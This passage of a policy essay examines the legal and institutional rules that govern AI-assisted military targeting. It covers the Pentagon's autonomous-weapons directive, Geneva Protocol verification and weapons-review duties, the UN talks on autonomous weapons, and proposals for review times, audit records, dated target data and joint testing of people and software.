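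The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define this phrase or set a minimum time or amount of information. Some flexibility makes sense, since a Patriot crew with a minute to decide cannot study a target as a planner can. But without a definition, a commander could call a 20-second check appropriate. The directive is more specific about equipment. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, and the relevant staff must be able to audit the data sources.

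The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human operator in the loop, and it permits weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same point about the 2012 version. Yet in a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

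Even if the directive covered ranking programs, it might not prevent a strike like the one in Minab. It is meant to reduce "unintended engagements", the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. In Minab, the missiles hit a building on the target list, so more reliable missiles would have hit it too. Before officials field an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, the directive requires them to have a way to monitor changes in its data inputs that could cause failures. That would have been useful in Minab, but no such requirement applies to a ranking program that reads an old database.

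Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to have become public by late November.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the kill chain itself as a weapon system. That could bring ranking programs under the directive. But the kill chain also includes satellites, translation tools and databases, and three senior officials could not review every update to all of them. A narrower rule could cover only software that proposes a particular person, building or aircraft as a target. An article on the legal site Just Security argues that the directive needs tighter definitions rather than an overhaul,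 because people confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards these duties as customary law, which binds all states, and the Pentagon accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

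The duty applies to officers who use Maven or Lavender just as it did to officers who used paper maps, but it gives them little guidance on how to use the software. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that the law holds commanders responsible for their targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where they may use AI in the kill chain.

How much an army must verify depends on the word "feasible", which states commonly interpret as practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. A crew under missile attack may therefore check less than a planner choosing buildings weeks in advance. It is less clear whether an army can excuse a short review by citing time pressure it created. Surprise can be a good military reason to strike many targets at once, but if every self-imposed deadline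 were an excuse, an army could reduce its duty to verify by working faster. The better interpretation is that an army must also consider attacking fewer targets on the first day or starting its reviews earlier.

Better software can make more checks feasible. When an analyst had to compare a building's old and new satellite images, an army could plausibly claim that it was unable to do this for a thousand sites. If a program can compare them all overnight, failing to check is much harder to excuse.

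A commander who made every feasible check and still hit a school would not have violated Article 57. The duty to make these checks is hard to enforce from outside, because investigators need to know what information the staff had and what else they could have obtained, and most of that is secret.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of the same protocol requires states to determine whether using a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would violate international law in some or all circumstances. Lawyers disagree about whether this covers targeting software. A program that ranks targets could count as part of a method of warfare if an army organises its attacks around it, even though the program isn't a weapon.

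The most dangerous decisions might still come after such a review. Lavender's reviewers would have needed to know the threshold, the checks on each name and the number of civilian deaths that commanders would accept. According to the Israeli officers who described the system, all of these changed during the war. A legal review could still be useful if it approved a program only for a specific purpose, such as suggesting people for analysts to investigate, and the army had to repeat the review before using it for anything else. But the review could not detect outdated data, such as an entry, among thousands in a database, for a building that had since become a school.

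US policy requires legal reviews when the Pentagon buys or modifies autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants faster reviews of counter-drone weapons, and a September 2026 memo calls for them within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review, even though a crew may fire at what these systems detect.

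### The UN talks

Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The talks concern systems that select and engage targets without human intervention. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

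The word "lethal" has been controversial throughout the talks. Some states and campaigners want to drop it because the same weapon might kill one person, wound another or only destroy a truck. Others want to keep it because it defines the mandate for the talks. Dropping the word would bring more weapons into the discussion, but not programs that recommend targets, such as Lavender and Maven. The experts' working drafts from 2024 and 2025 describe a system that combines weapons with other technology and can engage a target by itself, which these programs do not do.

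A treaty along these lines could even encourage armies to rely on weak human approval. If it restricted weapons that attack without human intervention, an army could add an officer who approves each target in a few seconds and argue that the restriction no longer applied. The experts' drafts partly addressed this by calling for human judgement and control appropriate to the context, but an army could interpret that phrase as loosely as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment".

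The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Because the treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, one objection can block a decision.

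Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC regretted that the conference had not started treaty negotiations immediately. The ICRC pointed out that 163 states had voted in a UN General Assembly committee the month before to call for negotiations, also on autonomous weapons.

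### Texts that cover decision support but do not bind

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain, proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea. The resolution is not limited to weapons, and it affirms that international law applies to military AI at every stage from design to use. A second resolution, in 2025, provided for informal discussions in Geneva in 2026. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations and are not legally binding.

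The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. Its definition of military AI explicitly includes decision-support systems. Endorsing states promise to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, to test systems for their intended purpose, and to train staff to understand a system's limits and guard against automation bias.

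These promises address the causes of the errors at Minab and in the chatbot report much more directly than the weapons rules do. But like the US–Chinese agreement on nuclear decisions, the declaration is only a political commitment, and has no inspectors. Three years after its launch, parts of the US government still had no common standard for verifying what a chatbot produced.

### The dispute over new limits

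The ICRC wants binding rules on autonomous weapons and has also argued for limits on decision-support software. Its advisers have suggested restricting the tasks armed forces use such software for, and slowing decisions where that would help protect civilians. They also want people to make the judgements the law requires, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, rather than just accept a program's answer.

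The US government says existing law and human decision-making are enough. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Hegseth told senators in the spring of 2026. A reasonable legal argument for this position is that the duty to verify a target applies to any technology, including tools no treaty drafter has imagined, whereas a detailed rule about today's software could soon be obsolete.

A general duty requires staff and procedures to carry it out. Congress ordered the creation of a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2022. According to ProPublica's *Amid Mounting War Casualties, Pete Hegseth “Defunded and Impeded” Efforts*, the Pentagon's inspector general has since found the department's civilian-protection work largely "inactive". Ten Democratic lawmakers said the cuts to this work might violate federal law. If an administration can let a programme required by statute lapse,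 a legal duty is weak evidence that anyone is carrying it out.

At a hearing of the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September 2026, witnesses argued that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions that rely on AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The experiments on automation bias support this argument, since people with formal authority often approved wrong advice. War on the Rocks also describes a "triage trap", in which software determines the options a commander sees. A commander can reject every bad target on a list of 20 and still never learn about a better option ranked 21st.

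Other officials worry more about delay. In his counter-drone memo, Hegseth tells commanders to weigh the risk of waiting alongside the risk of using a system, and requires anyone who rejects a request to sign an explanation. Delay is a reasonable concern when drones are attacking a base, because soldiers may die while lawyers and engineers finish their reviews. But if only refusals need a signed explanation, officials have an incentive to approve. Requiring one for approvals too would remove that bias.

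The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine applies the argument about speed to targeting in general. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the April 2026 revision describes future AI systems that initiate actions while people monitor them. It suggests that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and says clear ethical guidelines are needed, but provides none. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

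Air defence allows much less time for a decision than a planned strike on a building does, so a single limit for all decision support would be either too strict for air defence or too loose for planned strikes.

Companies have also tried to set limits. Lyngaas reports that the Pentagon was in a legal battle with Anthropic, which had insisted on restricting how its AI was used. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" contrary to its policy. That gives suppliers a strong reason not to insist on restrictions. It is also doubtful whether a company should decide how an elected government fights, though the government's own rules leave gaps that a contract could fill.

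By July 2026, some US senators were trying to restrict military AI, but *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) found that important gaps remained. In September, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials, concerned that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it and that this may have led to faulty operations (Briseño, 2026, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*).

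### A minimum review time

A minimum review time for each target would address the 20-second checks reported in Gaza. If each review had to last half an hour, an analyst could approve at most 16 targets in an eight-hour day, and a team of 25 could approve 400. A commander who wanted to hit 1,000 targets on the first day would have to start the reviews at least two and a half days ahead, find more analysts or shorten the list.

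A half-hour minimum for reviewing each target would do more to limit the pace of a campaign than to improve each review. An analyst could spend the half hour rereading a record that contains no sign of the error, or leave the file open and do something else. Missile defence and targets about to move would need exemptions, and commanders might then classify too many targets as urgent. No government is publicly known to have adopted a fixed minimum, and according to NDTV, AI is expected under the new US doctrine to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it.

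### Records of machine involvement

In a March 2026 letter quoted in Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth*, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether the military had used Maven to identify the school in Minab as a target and whether a person had verified the target. Automatic records could have answered much of this within hours by showing which tool proposed the site, what each reviewer saw and which warnings appeared. War on the Rocks argues that militaries improve by reconstructing such decisions, as they did after the 2021 Kabul strike, and cannot do so if nobody can trace how a program chose a target.

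Records could also expose superficial reviews before anyone dies. Suppose 10 per cent of a program's recommendations are wrong, independently of one another, and a reviewer catches half of the wrong ones. The chance that this reviewer approves 100 recommendations in a row is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6 per cent

A supervisor who found such a run would have good reason to suspect that the reviewer was not really checking. But if only 1 per cent of recommendations were wrong, the same reviewer would approve 100 in a row about 61 per cent of the time, so the run would be weak evidence. A supervisor therefore needs a longer record to tell whether a reviewer is checking a more accurate program.

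The Pentagon has already adopted this idea for writing software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026. Teams must treat AI-generated code as "unverified input", record the models and versions they used, and have a person approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. No equivalent public rule covers intelligence reports that analysts write with AI, although one such report nearly led troops to board a ship.

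A record can prevent a mistake only if someone reads it in time. It can show that a reviewer opened a satellite image but not whether they paid attention to it. The armed forces can also keep the record secret, as they have kept the report on Minab.

### Dated and sourced target data

This proposal addresses the Minab error most directly. Every entry in a target database would show when someone last confirmed it and from what evidence. Databases often record when an entry was last edited, but an analyst who corrects a spelling or glances at a compound without checking each building can make the entry look up to date when nobody has confirmed its contents. A good record would also date a building's position and its use separately, because the position can stay correct for decades after soldiers leave and pupils move in.

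Commanders reportedly bypassed alerts about old intelligence, so dates alone would not have been enough. A stronger rule would keep an expired entry off the strike list until someone added new evidence. But thousands of entries could expire at once, which would make real military sites temporarily unavailable as targets. Commanders would need a way to override the rule in an emergency, but they could be required to justify each target separately, which would make it hard to approve hundreds together.

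The United States has adopted parts of this. Its databases carry alerts, and the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles call for auditable data sources, but no public US rule keeps an expired record off a strike list.

### Testing people and machines together

A program's accuracy in a laboratory doesn't show how many of its errors will get past the staff who use it. Under Directive 3000.09, before an autonomous weapon that requires senior review enters service, officials must verify that its controls, doctrine and training have been shown to let people exercise appropriate judgement. Semi-autonomous weapons also need realistic operational tests and trained operators. This proposal is the closest of the four to existing US policy, but no comparable public requirement covers the ranking programs outside the directive.

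If staff in an exercise catch all of 60 planted errors, the testers can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of such errors get through. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1 per cent do, the staff would have to catch all of about 300. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, so a school with an outdated military label is a much better test than coordinates in the middle of the sea.

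Such a test would have to match the pace and staffing of a real campaign, and the armed forces would need to repeat it after major software updates. It would also have to count the good targets that staff reject, so that staff cannot pass by rejecting every target. Staff would have to learn the results, unlike the Patriot crews of 2003.

### Who is responsible?

The Pentagon told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of AI lies with the human operator and the chain of command, not the software. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11 also promises clear lines of accountability. These statements rule out blaming a machine, but they do not determine which person is responsible when an analyst trusted the database, a planner trusted the analyst and a commander trusted the planner.

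A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces, no matter which officer made the mistake or how many people shared the work, and it may owe compensation. But victims can rarely bring a foreign government before a court that can order it to pay.

Criminal responsibility is much narrower. The war crime of attacking civilians generally requires intent, so a person who honestly believed that a school was a naval base would usually not be guilty of it. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough. A commander can be guilty for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes, but only if a subordinate committed one. If everyone in the chain made an honest mistake, no one may be guilty of a crime, even though a hundred children died.

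The military can discipline people for negligence, as it did when the captain of the USS John S. McCain pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. Whether a person was negligent depends mainly on whether it was reasonable to rely on the previous step. It usually is if checking was someone else's job and nothing suggested a problem. It is much less reasonable for an officer whose job was to check the record, or for a commander who saw a warning and dismissed it.

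Companies are harder to hold responsible. Palantir can fairly deny responsibility for a false record that the government supplied. A company that misled its customer about what the software checked would have a weaker defence, although US law gives military contractors considerable protection from lawsuits.

Punishing only the last person to approve a target would often be unfair, because that person may have had the least time and no access to the original evidence. Armed forces could instead name the person who must confirm each important fact, such as a building's current use, and give that person the means to do it. Senior commanders would then be responsible for the decisions that only they can make, including how many targets to attack in a day and how many people should check them.
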